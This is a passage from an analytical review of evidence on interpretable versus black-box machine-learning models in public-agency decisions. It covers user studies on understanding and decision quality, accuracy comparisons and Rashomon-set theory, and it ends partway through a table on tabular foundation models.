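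Xuan and colleagues' results also don't fit the simplest version of the hypothesis. Their decision tree used three inputs and their logistic regression used seven, but people understood the information stated about each model roughly equally well. Participants also gave the complete model lower ratings for sufficient detail than a bar chart of feature importance, which contains far less information. They may not have been able to get the details they wanted from the tree or the equation.

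Even if overload is real, Rudin could reply that it is a reason to build smaller models, not a reason for agencies to prefer models whose workings staff can't see.

### Inputs that make no sense to the reader

A model with a simple form can still contain inputs that confuse its users. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county who decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. They work in teams and spend five to ten minutes on each case.

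The county was introducing a linear model trained on 461 facts about each case, many of which had weights at or near zero. The model predicted how likely the authorities were to remove the child from home within two years and converted that likelihood into a risk score from 1 to 20. When the screeners tried the model with only the score, one team said they did not know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately.

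The researchers then built a tool that showed how much each fact, or "factor", had raised or lowered the score. They tested it with 13 screeners, using real descriptions of past reports and artificial data for the factors. The screeners found the page showing each factor's contribution helpful in 91.8% of their case analyses, but some of the factors confused them. One screener noted that two missing dates of birth had lowered a child's risk score, "which I can't imagine is protective".

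Other problems came from how the developers had coded the data. The model used a child's age both as a number and as a set of yes-or-no factors, such as whether the child was under one year old. One of these age factors could contribute a lot while another contributed nothing, which looked contradictory. Some screeners also struggled with factors labelled "true" or "false".

Zytek and colleagues changed the display to show only ten factors at first, combine related ones, and use plain statements such as "child does not have siblings". Combining factors in a linear model doesn't distort anything, because their contributions add up. If a child's age in years contributes −0.1 and her age group contributes +0.5, her age contributes +0.4 in total.

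The missing dates of birth are harder to deal with. Even with clearer wording, a screener wouldn't know why a gap in the records should lower a child's risk. The developers would have to find out what the gap stands for, or remove the factor and accept any loss of accuracy. Bell and colleagues similarly removed zip codes from their housing models.

Rudin might say that the screener's puzzlement was useful, because people can challenge a strange factor only if they can see it. That is a good argument for showing the factors, but not for readable models in particular, because the contributions in the tool came from SHAP, which could have revealed the same factor in a black box.

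Zytek and colleagues conclude that even simple models may confuse people, and that understandable factors may matter most. Their study directly supports the first claim, but the second is more tentative because they did not compare the linear model with a black box or measure whether the screeners made better decisions. They also noticed that the screeners had almost no interest in how the model worked and mainly wanted information about the case in front of them.

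### Reading in more than a display contains

People can also understand everything a display shows and still draw conclusions it doesn't support. Xuan and colleagues tested this with 200 adults in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. They randomly assigned 101 people to a logistic regression and 99 to a decision tree. The models estimated the risk of a chronic disease from up to seven facts, such as age and blood sugar.

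Each person saw four explanations: the model itself, a bar chart of feature importance, a map of how the prediction changed as two inputs varied, and a counterfactual describing what would have changed the result. Each explanation concerned a different disease and patient, so people could not carry over what they had learned from one to the next.

For each explanation, people judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation contained enough information to judge one statement true or false, but not the other. A bar chart of feature importance, for example, shows that a model relies heavily on body mass index (BMI), but not whether a higher BMI raises or lowers the predicted risk.

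When the explanation gave enough information to answer the question, 85% of people answered correctly with the map, 68% with the importance chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. When it didn't, people did much worse. The highest share who recognised that they could not tell was 39%, with the counterfactual. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight questions, but people chose it less than twice on average.

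With the importance chart and the model itself, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were significantly more confident than people who recognised that they could not tell. People who understood the stated information better were not significantly better at noticing what was missing.

Some of these mistakes are reasonable. A high BMI goes with a higher risk of diabetes, so people who assume the model links the two will often be right. But the assumption can fail without warning, as it did for the French bank's algorithm, which was more likely to approve the larger loan. Some participants may also have avoided "cannot infer" because it felt like failing to answer.

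The researchers conclude that explanations are more misleading when they are easier to understand, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that people overlook gaps in general. The study found no statistically significant evidence that people were worse at noticing gaps in the map or the importance chart than in the model itself. They did significantly better with the counterfactual than with the other three. Each explanation also had its own statements, and some may have been harder than others.

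These results aren't evidence for black boxes either, because both models were readable. An explanation of a black box can leave out just as much and may also describe the model incorrectly.

As a remedy, Xuan and colleagues suggest combining explanations that fill each other's gaps. Many people wrongly assumed that the two inputs in a counterfactual were the most important ones, and the researchers suggest that showing an importance ranking beside it would correct them. They had not tested this idea. In the experiment by Bell and colleagues, most of the housing group chose a lower-ranked input even though a ranking was shown with the tree diagram, which is a reason for caution.

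### Data scientists make mistakes too

An agency might expect its analysts to avoid these errors. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied data scientists who used either SHAP or a readable model called a generalized additive model. As *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) describes it, such a model adds up a separate function for each input, sometimes with extra functions for pairs of inputs:

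score = f₁(grade) + f₂(absences) + f₃(home, bus) + …

Each single-input function can be drawn as a curve, and each two-input function as a heat map. The curve for absences could be flat up to 10 days and then rise steeply, which a fixed weight can't represent.

Kaur and colleagues first watched 11 data scientists explore a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. In one, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, which produced a suspicious spike in the model's predictions at that age. Only four of the 11 noticed. One participant using the additive model said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, though they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

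The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score axis meant in charts of individual predictions, and 1.9% could for the other two types of chart. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions. Scores like these are usually in log-odds, so someone who reads them as percentage points will badly misjudge the risk. One extra unit raises a risk of 50% to 73%, but a risk of 5% only to about 13%.

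The survey also contains some of the best evidence for readable models. Compared with people who used SHAP, people who used the additive model answered more questions about the charts correctly, felt more confident and found the work less demanding. The researchers also gave some participants charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features seemed to matter most. Among these participants, those using the additive model had more doubts than those using SHAP about whether the underlying model was reasonable.

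The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model type, because the charts also differed. SHAP explained a separate black-box model made of many trees, which was about as accurate as the additive one. The advantage could come from clearer charts, the readable model or both. The advantage also didn't make people significantly more cautious about deploying the model.

In the survey, people with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately. A smaller follow-up, *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), observed 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists using SHAP and found no sign that the experts did better. The novices got 80.9% of the questions right and the experts 74.2%, a gap that could easily be chance because it is smaller than its standard error of about 7 points.

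In Naqvi and colleagues' study, novices examined the charts closely but tended to accept them as the truth about the data. Experts skimmed, relied on their own hypotheses, and sometimes blamed SHAP for problems in the data or the model. The study did not test a readable model, but an agency that hired experienced analysts would still need to check how they read its display.

### Whether better displays would solve the problem

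Defenders of readable models can answer most of this evidence by blaming a badly drawn tree, an overlong formula, a poorly chosen input or a lack of training. They can argue that a better readable model would avoid the problem. Bell and colleagues accept part of this reply, saying their results may show a need for better displays of readable models and for teaching staff concepts such as feature importance.

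In an experiment on university admissions by Cheng and colleagues, people's scores depended on how the researchers presented the same linear model.

Researchers are also redesigning the models. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) presents an additive model that plots an input's effect separately under different conditions. In the school-bus example, one plot could show that taking the bus is associated with failing for students in town, and another that it is associated with passing for students in the countryside. Readers would not have to work this out from the order of the questions in a tree.

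In one test, 25 people, from novices to experts, answered five warm-up questions about a new type of additive model, and 83.2% of their answers were correct. This shows that people can learn to read the model's plots, but not that they read them better than the plots of the older type. Participants answered questions about the new model first and saw the older type with only one dataset, so practice and difficulty could both have affected the comparison.

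*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* explores tailoring readable models to individual users. This could help a counsellor who finds one curve easier to follow than another. But if two counsellors had different models, the models might give Ana different scores, and the district would have to explain why.

Another approach is to correct misreadings as they happen. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) tested conversational guidance with 316 people, using explanations of credit decisions. The guidance targets the kind of mistake Xuan and colleagues found, in which people draw conclusions that go beyond what an explanation covers. An agency could use guidance like this with interpretable or black-box models.

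Many other remedies also work for a forest, which can have an adjustable display, clearly worded inputs and a short list of contributions. Readable models still have one advantage, because what people learn from one case can apply exactly to the next. Once the counsellor knows that each absence adds 0.01 to Dina's score, she knows what it adds for every other pupil. In a forest, the same absence may affect another pupil's score differently.

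If people need a well-designed screen, sensible inputs and some training to understand a readable model, an agency can't assume that its staff will understand the model just because they can see how it works. It has to test the model on them, as it would test a black box with an explanation.

Defenders of the claim could also use this reply to excuse any result. They could dismiss the low scores for the housing tree by calling it a bad tree, and do the same with the next one. To make the claim testable, they would have to choose the tree and its display in advance and predict how well people will do with them.

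## Whether seeing inside a model improves decisions

Even if the district tests its counsellor and finds that she understands the formula well, it still doesn't know whether she will choose the right pupils. To do that, she has to follow the model when it is more accurate than she is and overrule it when it is wrong, as it might be about the boy who spent a term in hospital. Rudin expects people who can see how a model works to do both better.

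Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested that expectation in four experiments. They registered their hypotheses before collecting data, so they could not pick a favorable comparison after seeing the results.

### Guessing what a flat sold for

Online workers in the United States estimated what flats on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, such as its size and its distance from the subway, and most people also saw a price predicted by a linear formula. The researchers varied only how they presented the formula, which had two or eight inputs and visible or hidden weights. For ordinary flats, they chose cases where the two-input and eight-input formulas gave the same price to the nearest $100,000.

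This design avoids a problem in the experiment by Bell and colleagues, which compared three different models (a tree, a formula and a forest), one of which might simply have been easier to guess. Its drawback is that the "black box" was a short formula with its weights hidden and no post-hoc explanation, though participants had no reason to think it was simple.

The published weights and predictions imply this two-input formula:

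predicted price = $1,000 × square feet + $350,000 × bathrooms − $260,000

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom had no model to help them. The others practised on ten flats and then saw twelve new ones. For each new flat, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the two-input formula were much better than the other groups at guessing the model's predictions. Showing people the eight-input formula made their guesses worse than those of people who saw no weights. The largest gap between groups was $129,000, for flats with an average price of about $1.2 million.

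The differences in people's own price estimates were far smaller. On ordinary flats, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better by copying it. But people who saw the two-input formula stayed no closer to their model's predictions than people whose eight-input formula was hidden (p = 0.5). The average errors of the four groups with a model were within about $16,000 of each other, roughly 1% of the average price. Having a model did help, since people without one made larger errors on these flats.

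People with the visible two-input formula also reported more confidence in the model than people with the hidden eight-input one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they didn't follow the model more closely, and the difference in confidence didn't recur in the second experiment.

### The flat with three bathrooms

The last two flats were unusual. The researchers invented one of them, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-input formula prices it at:

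$726,000 + $1,050,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

The formula would value the same flat at $816,000 if it had one bathroom. It adds $700,000 for two more bathrooms, even though they would take up much of the living space.

The researchers had expected people who could see the weight on bathrooms to notice the problem, but those people corrected the price less than people who couldn't see it (p = 0.003). The group with the visible two-input formula estimated $1.48 million on average, almost the same as the $1.5 million on their screens. The effect of showing the weights was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation by a rough calculation from the published statistics.

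New York prices might have confused people who live elsewhere, so the second experiment, with 750 new participants, used prices one-tenth as high. The effect appeared again, at about a third of a standard deviation.

The other unusual flat was a real one, with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It sold for $649,000, while the two-input formula predicted $1.19 million. People with no model made better estimates for this flat than people with one. Among people with a model, those who could see the weights made larger errors in both experiments. The main measure was the distance between a person's estimate and the model's prediction, and for this flat it did not differ significantly between people who could see the weights and people who couldn't. But that measure ignores direction, so an estimate above the model's inflated price looks like a correction.

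The counsellor could make a similar mistake about the boy who was in hospital. The formula shows her that his low grade raises his score, and the arithmetic is right, but the formula doesn't include his hospital stay, so she has to notice that herself.

### Why the effect disappeared and came back

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve flats before they saw any model. They then saw the model's predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers calculated how far each person moved towards the model:

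weight of advice = change in the person's estimate ÷ distance from the first estimate to the model's prediction

If a counsellor puts Ana's risk at 0.30, sees the forest's score of 0.58 and settles on 0.44, she has moved 0.14 out of a possible 0.28, so her weight of advice is 0.5. In the experiment, average weights ranged from 0.55 to 0.64, and the visible two-input formula and the hidden eight-input one did not differ significantly in the planned comparison. Both visible formulas had the highest average, 0.64, so the experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit from seeing the formula. When the hidden model's predictions were labelled as coming from a "Human Expert", people followed them about as closely as they did without that label.

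This time, people who could see the weights were no worse at correcting the overpriced flats. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, people had already looked carefully at each flat before a formula could distract them. Second, they revised their estimates with their own first guess on the screen, whereas in the earlier experiments the screen showed their guess of the model's prediction. In those experiments, people who knew the formula guessed high for the flat with three bathrooms, which may have pulled their own estimates up. People with the hidden model guessed lower because they wrongly assumed it would allow for the odd layout.

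The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the step of guessing the model's prediction. It used only the two-input formula and two invented flats, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Half the participants saw a red message that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who could see the weights again corrected the model less, by a little over a third of a standard deviation. Their guesses about the model can't have caused this, because they hadn't made any. With the message, people corrected the model more, and the difference between visible and hidden weights was no longer significant.

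The researchers blame information overload, meaning that the weights distract people from the flat's odd details. The results also fit another explanation, which is that a visible weight of $350,000 per bathroom gives people a reason for the high price and may make it seem justified. A warning could help in either case. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by replacing the weights with irrelevant text of the same length.

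An agency could ask staff for their own judgement before showing them the model's, and could flag unusual cases. Both measures work with readable and black-box models. But a computer can only flag what is in the records, and the district's database may not mention the boy's stay in hospital, so asking the counsellor first would be more useful for him.

Part of this study supports Rudin. The researchers designed the overpriced flats after reading the formula and seeing that it put an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms. Although seeing this weight did not help members of the public during the task, it helped the researchers find the fault beforehand.

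### Counsellors in Portuguese job centres

The participants who answered questions about flats were not valuers, and their answers had no consequences. Researchers in Portugal have studied officials doing their own jobs. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) describes how the national employment agency uses a model to sort unemployed people by their risk of being out of work for a year or more. Job counsellors then assign them support such as retraining or job-search training.

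From October 2019 to June 2020, researchers tested a new black-box model in six job centres. The model combined many decision trees and used 95 inputs. In three centres, chosen at random, 79 counsellors saw the model's risk rating (low, medium or high), its score and a list of six important inputs, produced with SHAP. The 77 counsellors in the other three centres saw only the rating and the score. All the counsellors could keep or change the rating, and they reported their confidence in the final assessment on a scale from 1 to 5.

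Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2021) reported in *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* that explanations of the model's outputs slightly increased confidence but had a negligible effect on decision quality.

That average seems to include some harmful effects. In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) compared the counsellors' final assessments with what happened to the jobseekers in the 5,728 cases that the model had rated high risk. They found that the model and the counsellors tended to disagree on one input, a college education, which raised the model's risk rating but which counsellors treated as a sign of lower risk.

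When college education was not among the six most important inputs, counsellors who saw the SHAP list were right 3.5 percentage points less often than those who didn't. When it was among them, the gap grew by 10.4 points, to about 14. Most of the extra loss in accuracy came from cases where counsellors changed the model's rating. Wan and colleagues think the list drew attention to the one input that counsellors disagreed with and away from other facts about the person.

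The SHAP list raised counsellors' confidence more when it agreed with their apparent beliefs. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability’s Gain is Optimality’s Loss?*, identified seven inputs that seemed to drive the counsellors' assessments. The more of these inputs the list contained, the more confidence rose, and the rise was 0.28 points larger with at least four of them than with none. The researchers call this confirmation bias. But they inferred the counsellors' beliefs from assessments the counsellors made after seeing the model's rating, so some of those beliefs may have come from the model.

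The accuracy results are less certain than they would be if the researchers had randomised the 5,728 cases individually, because they randomised whole centres instead. There are only 20 ways to divide six centres into two groups of three, so even the most extreme of the 20 possible results would occur by chance one time in 20. A local difference between the centres could therefore explain part of the gap, but only if it mattered more for graduates.

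The counsellors' decisions could also affect the outcomes used to judge them. If a counsellor keeps a high-risk rating and arranges retraining that helps the person find a job, the rating counts as wrong even though it led to that help. The pandemic also complicates the comparison. Assessments of people who registered in the first half of 2020 were correct about eight percentage points more often than those from late 2019, perhaps because so many people then stayed unemployed. Under those conditions, a counsellor who lowered a high-risk rating would look worse than usual.

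Agencies may still have good reason to let counsellors change ratings. Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024), in *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling*, find that counsellors in Flanders appear to have valuable private information about jobseekers. Agencies want counsellors to use that information, and it is a better reason to overrule a model than disliking one of its listed inputs.

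The Portuguese trial compared a black box with and without an explanation. No trial with caseworkers or judges seems to have tested whether a readable model leads to better decisions than a black box. A published formula would have shown the weight on college education just as plainly, so the counsellors might have reacted the same way. But they could have seen how large that weight was compared with the others, which might have reassured them.

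### Fraud analysts

To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to separate its effect from the prediction's. A study of five anaesthetists did not do this, according to Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. The study compared doctors who had a model's predictions and SHAP explanations with doctors who had neither, so the predictions alone could have produced all of the improvement.

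In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three professional fraud analysts decide whether to accept or reject real payments to an online retailer. They compared decisions made with only the payment details, with the details and the model's score, and with the details, the score and a post-hoc explanation from SHAP or one of two other methods.

The analysts were slowest but most accurate without the model's help. Showing them the model's score made them faster but much less accurate, and adding an explanation recovered only some of the lost accuracy. A company that already shows its analysts a score could therefore conclude that explanations help, while one that shows them nothing would do better not to introduce the model, unless it values speed more than accuracy.

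Amarasinghe and colleagues ran the experiment again with the same analysts and the same retailer, but made it more like the analysts' real work:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of payments that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, the real rate |
| Choices | Accept or reject | Accept, reject or pass to a senior analyst |
| Main measure | Share of decisions that were right | Revenue lost through wrong decisions |
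| Payments per display | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Extra comparisons | None | Random and irrelevant explanations |

This time they found no evidence that the explanations were of any additional use.

The share of payments that are fraudulent can affect which analyst is more accurate. Suppose one analyst catches 90% of frauds but wrongly rejects 30% of honest payments, and another catches 70% and wrongly rejects 10%. If half of the payments are fraudulent, both are right 80% of the time. If 15% are, the first is right 73% of the time and the second 87%. A display that made analysts more suspicious could therefore seem harmless in the first experiment but make their decisions less accurate in the real job.

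Counting right decisions also gives a $20 mistake the same weight as a $2,000 one. The new measure divided the revenue lost through wrong decisions by the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in. It accounted for the different costs of accepting a fraud and turning away an honest customer. The district would similarly need to decide how much weight to give each kind of mistake, because giving a place to a pupil who would have passed anyway may be less serious than leaving out one who then fails.

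Both experiments tested the same three analysts, and another analyst might have used the explanations well. The experiments also mainly covered payments that the model was unsure about. The retailer automatically accepts 82.1% of payments and rejects 3.2%, and its analysts review most of the rest. An explanation may not help much when the score is uncertain. But a counsellor's judgement also matters most in borderline cases.

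### When better understanding lowers trust

Agencies often want staff to trust a model, and may judge a display by whether it increases trust. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* gives a reason not to judge displays this way. Its 818 participants saw explanations from a fictional lender's model, which used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. On test data, the main version approved loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

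The researchers first compared six displays of this black-box model. People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, with a correlation of −0.28. Perceived bias accounted for nearly all of this. Each extra point on the test of understanding went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust:

0.27 × (−2.35) ≈ −0.63

Once the researchers allowed for perceived bias, understanding had no significant relationship with trust. They then made three further comparisons to find out what was causing what. The effects below are in standard deviations:

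| Change | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit numbers to a display | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Making the bias harder to notice | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

People were right to trust the model less when shown the explicit numbers, which helped them see that it treated women worse. A counsellor who discovers that a tutoring model gives girls lower scores than boys with the same records should likewise rely on it less. In the last row, the model was as biased as before, but people trusted it more because the display had become more complicated. An agency that picked the display its staff trusted most could therefore hide the model's bias from them.

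The participants rated their trust in the model but didn't use it to make any decisions. The experiments with flats showed that people can report more confidence in a model without following it more closely. Someone who distrusts the biased lending model also won't necessarily overrule it in the right cases, which would require taking a second look at the women it refused.

The bias may also have been unusually easy to suspect because sex was one of only five inputs on the screen. Some participants considered even the fairer model discriminatory. A model can discriminate less visibly through an input such as a postcode, and it isn't clear whether the same displays would reveal this.

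### The objection to simple test tasks

Most of the evidence about tested understanding comes from tasks that caseworkers rarely perform, such as predicting a model's output. The counsellor doesn't need to predict the output, because it is on her screen. Amarasinghe and colleagues think it unlikely that being able to predict outputs is either necessary or sufficient for making good decisions. They cite a 2020 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which how well people predicted a model's output using explanations did not indicate how well those explanations would help them with a real task. Neither did people's opinions of the explanations.

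In the first experiment with flats, the groups differed far more in how well they predicted the model's output than in how well they estimated prices. The group that predicted the output best also came closest to repeating the model's mistake about the flat with three bathrooms.

If the objection is right, an agency can't use tests of understanding to choose the display that leads to the best decisions, though the results are still evidence about understanding. This weakens arguments for both readable and black-box models. In the French loan experiment, the readable points score helped people say what would change the outcome, but a loan officer might not make better decisions with it. Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between readable and black-box models on their tasks, but switching to a black box might still make a school's decisions worse.

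The objection is weaker for tasks that resemble part of someone's job. If Ana's parents ask whether a grade of 12 would take her off the tutoring list, the counsellor has to predict the model's output to answer them.

Studies of real decisions also have problems, as the conflicting results of the two fraud experiments show. The fraud and job-centre studies tested explanations of black boxes, so they offer only indirect evidence about readable models. The experiments with flats tested a readable model, but on members of the public doing an invented task.

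Simple tests can still help to explain why a decision went wrong. A few questions about what the list meant would have shown whether the counsellors in Portugal misread the entry about college education or understood it and disagreed. Better wording could help with a misreading. If they disagreed, the agency would have to show them why graduates in its records stayed unemployed for longer, or find out whether the model was wrong about graduates.

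## Whether interpretable models cost accuracy

If a readable model predicts as well as a black box, doubts about whether people understand the readable model are a weak reason to replace it. The black box would be no better at choosing pupils for tutoring, and outsiders would lose a model they could check. These doubts matter more if the black box is clearly better at finding the pupils who will fail.

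Most policy data comes in tables, with a row for each person or building and a column for each fact. Bell and colleagues looked at about 80 policy projects on the Data Science for Social Good website and found that at least 75% used such tables. Rudin expects black boxes to have little advantage on this kind of data.

### The school and housing models

Bell and colleagues trained more models than they showed to participants. The extra models included readable ones, such as a logistic regression, and black boxes, such as XGBoost. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

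| | Education: accuracy | Education: precision at 25% | Housing: accuracy | Housing: precision at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Random forest (participants saw it) | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Linear formula (participants saw it) | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Decision tree (participants saw it) | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

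The best black-box model was one point more accurate overall than the best interpretable model in both education and housing. Precision at 25% was 0.77 for both models in education, but in housing it was 0.85 for XGBoost and 0.78 for the tree.

Suppose a county has 1,000 houses and its assessors can visit 250. Using XGBoost, they would visit about 213 houses worth $645,000 or more, compared with 195 using the tree. The seven-point difference therefore amounts to 17 or 18 visits. This does not show how useful those visits would be, since an expensive house can already have a correct tax assessment.

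Choosing the wrong interpretable model can reduce accuracy by more than this. In education, the decision tree scored 19 points below the logistic regression. With 250 tutoring places, using the tree would give nearly 50 more of them to pupils who would have passed anyway.

Participants never saw XGBoost, and the forest they saw only equalled the best readable model shown to them, which was the formula in education and the tree in housing. Bell and colleagues write that black boxes may be both the most accurate and the most explainable models, but they did not show that any single model was both. They say they chose the three models by precision at 25%, but they don't explain why they left out XGBoost and logistic regression, which both did better in education.

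The claim could still be true. Participants saw a ranking of inputs and perhaps a SHAP chart, not the random forest's trees, and XGBoost's results could be shown the same way. But XGBoost might rank the inputs differently or give different outputs for the same houses, so someone would have to test the claim.

### Checking the seven-point gap

The housing gap needs some care. Bell and colleagues also report recall at 25%, which is the share of all the expensive houses that the model places in its top quarter. Precision and recall both start from the number of expensive houses in that quarter, so dividing one by the other cancels it:

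precision ÷ recall = all expensive houses ÷ all houses in the top quarter

Nothing on the right depends on the model, so every model should have the same ratio on the same houses. The ratio should also be close to 1, because about a quarter of the houses sold for $645,000 or more.

| Housing | Precision at 25% | Recall at 25% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.77 | 1.01 |
| Logistic regression | 0.75 | 0.74 | 1.01 |
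| Linear formula | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| XGBoost | 0.85 | 0.77 | 1.10 |
| Decision tree | 0.78 | 0.70 | 1.11 |

The seven-point gap comes from the two models with the highest ratios. Rounding can't explain this, since it could lower XGBoost's ratio only to about 1.09.

The precision and recall figures fit a selection of about 226 houses in every 1,000 for XGBoost and about 224 for the tree, rather than 250. Tied scores might explain this. If several houses at the cut-off share a score and the software leaves them all out, the model selects fewer than 250, which tends to raise precision and lower recall. Ties are normal for a small tree but more surprising for XGBoost, which usually produces many different scores. Averaging over several splits of the data could also distort the ratio of precision to recall if the splits contained different shares of expensive houses, but the researchers'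 main method keeps those shares roughly equal.

The size of the gap is also uncertain when measured by recall. The best black box has a recall of 0.77 and the best readable model 0.74, a difference of about 8 of 250 expensive houses. But if XGBoost really selected fewer houses, it had fewer chances to find expensive ones, so its recall is understated. Until someone reruns the analysis, an agency shouldn't assume that a readable model would score seven points lower.

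The education ratios vary too, from 0.89 for the forest to 1.02 for the tree. The best recall scores in education are 0.80 for a black box and 0.79 for a readable model, which again looks like a near tie. The comparison is imprecise because a quarter of the 1,044 pupils is only 261, which gives each precision figure a standard error of about 2.6 points. A real difference of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

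### Comparisons on many datasets

*Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, an article from the business school INSEAD, describes a study of nearly 100 datasets from areas such as medical diagnosis and bankruptcy prediction. According to the article, a more explainable model could be used for almost 70% of them "without sacrificing accuracy".

In the study's own results, the best black box beat the best readable model on 62 of 90 datasets (69%). The readable model did at least as well on only 31%, nearly the reverse of the article's figure. That figure may include datasets where the readable model did slightly worse, or the two shares may have been swapped.

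On most datasets the readable model was only slightly less accurate than the black box, but on a few it was much less accurate. The researchers had limited the readable models to about seven rules, branches or weights, so larger ones might have lost less accuracy. Black boxes had a bigger advantage on datasets where a straight line could not separate the two outcomes, and a smaller one where much of the data was irrelevant.

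Training small models to copy the best black box's predictions may also reduce the loss. In the study, these models were slightly more accurate, on average, than small models trained on the original records, perhaps because the black box filters out some of the noise. Rudin's fidelity objection doesn't apply to this use, because the district would discard the forest and use the small tree to make the predictions.

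*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* gives a rough idea of the average loss in accuracy on eight datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. It measures performance by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. If 230 pupils in a district fail and 770 pass, there are 177,100 pairs of one failing and one passing pupil, and a model with an AUC of 0.90 puts 90% of them in the right order.

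A linear model scored 0.883, the additive model 0.900, and the four types of black box 0.917 on average. An agency that picked the best type of black box for each dataset could do better. The paper attributes the gap between the additive model and the black boxes to interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another, as in the earlier example of home and the school bus. Adding functions for some pairs of inputs might close part of the gap. The datasets cover subjects such as wine, spam and breast tumours, and a gap in AUC doesn't show how many of the 250 places would go to different people.

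An agency also can't easily tell in advance which readable model will do best. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. They found a fairly stable ranking for predicting amounts but none for predicting categories, such as pass or fail, where the characteristics of a dataset gave little guidance. Bell and colleagues' tree, for example, had the lowest precision of any real model in education but the highest of the readable models in housing. Billa and colleagues did not set out to measure the accuracy gap between readable and black-box models, but their results show that a single poor tree is weak evidence about readable models in general.

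### Why a simple model may do nearly as well

Rudin's explanation for small gaps is that noisy outcomes leave many different models with nearly the same error. Semenova, Rudin and Parr developed the mathematics in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019). They consider every model that satisfies this condition on the training data:

error of the model ≤ lowest possible error + θ

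Here θ (theta) is the extra error that the analyst will accept. If the lowest error is 11% and θ is one percentage point, every model with an error of up to 12% is acceptable. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, and their share of all the models under consideration is the Rashomon ratio.

A hypothetical example shows why a large ratio helps. Suppose one model in 10,000 qualifies and an analyst can build 100,000 different small trees. If the small trees were a random sample of all models, about ten of them would qualify, and the chance of finding none would be roughly 1 in 22,000.

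Small trees are not a random sample of models, though, and they may all fail to capture a pattern in the data, such as a smooth curve. Proving that a simple model is among the good ones therefore requires further assumptions, including some about how closely simple models can match complex ones. Where those assumptions fail, a large number of good models doesn't guarantee that any of them is simple.

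Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, asked why the Rashomon ratio, the share of models that perform about equally well, is often large for data on criminal justice, lending and education. They argue that noise leads analysts to switch to simpler models, because a complex model can fit random variation in old records and then do worse on new ones. The ratio is larger among these simpler models.

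Semenova and colleagues also argue that as this noise increases, models that perform almost equally well tend to disagree more about individual cases. Two models could each have a precision of 0.77 and choose different pupils. If the district replaced the forest with a formula, Ana might lose her place even if accuracy stayed the same.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a rule of thumb for judging whether a simple model is worth looking for. The analyst trains several very different kinds of model, and if they perform similarly, a simple and accurate one is more likely to exist. Bell and colleagues' seven housing models had similar accuracy, between 0.86 and 0.89. They were less clearly similar on precision at 25%, which ranged from 0.74 to 0.85, so an agency should apply the rule to the measure that matches its decision.

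### Tabular foundation models

For years, the strongest black-box models for tables were collections of decision trees, such as XGBoost. Tabular foundation models have now overtaken them on the main benchmarks. These are neural networks that developers train in advance on a very large number of tables, many of them artificial. The district would give such a model the records and results of its past pupils and the records of its new pupils, and the model would predict the new pupils' results without further training.

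TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets, rates methods by Elo, the system that ranks chess players. A lead of 400 points means winning about ten comparisons out of eleven. *TabArena* (2025) gives the ratings from June 2025, and Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce those from October 2026:

| | June 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated method | 1,569 | 1,957 |
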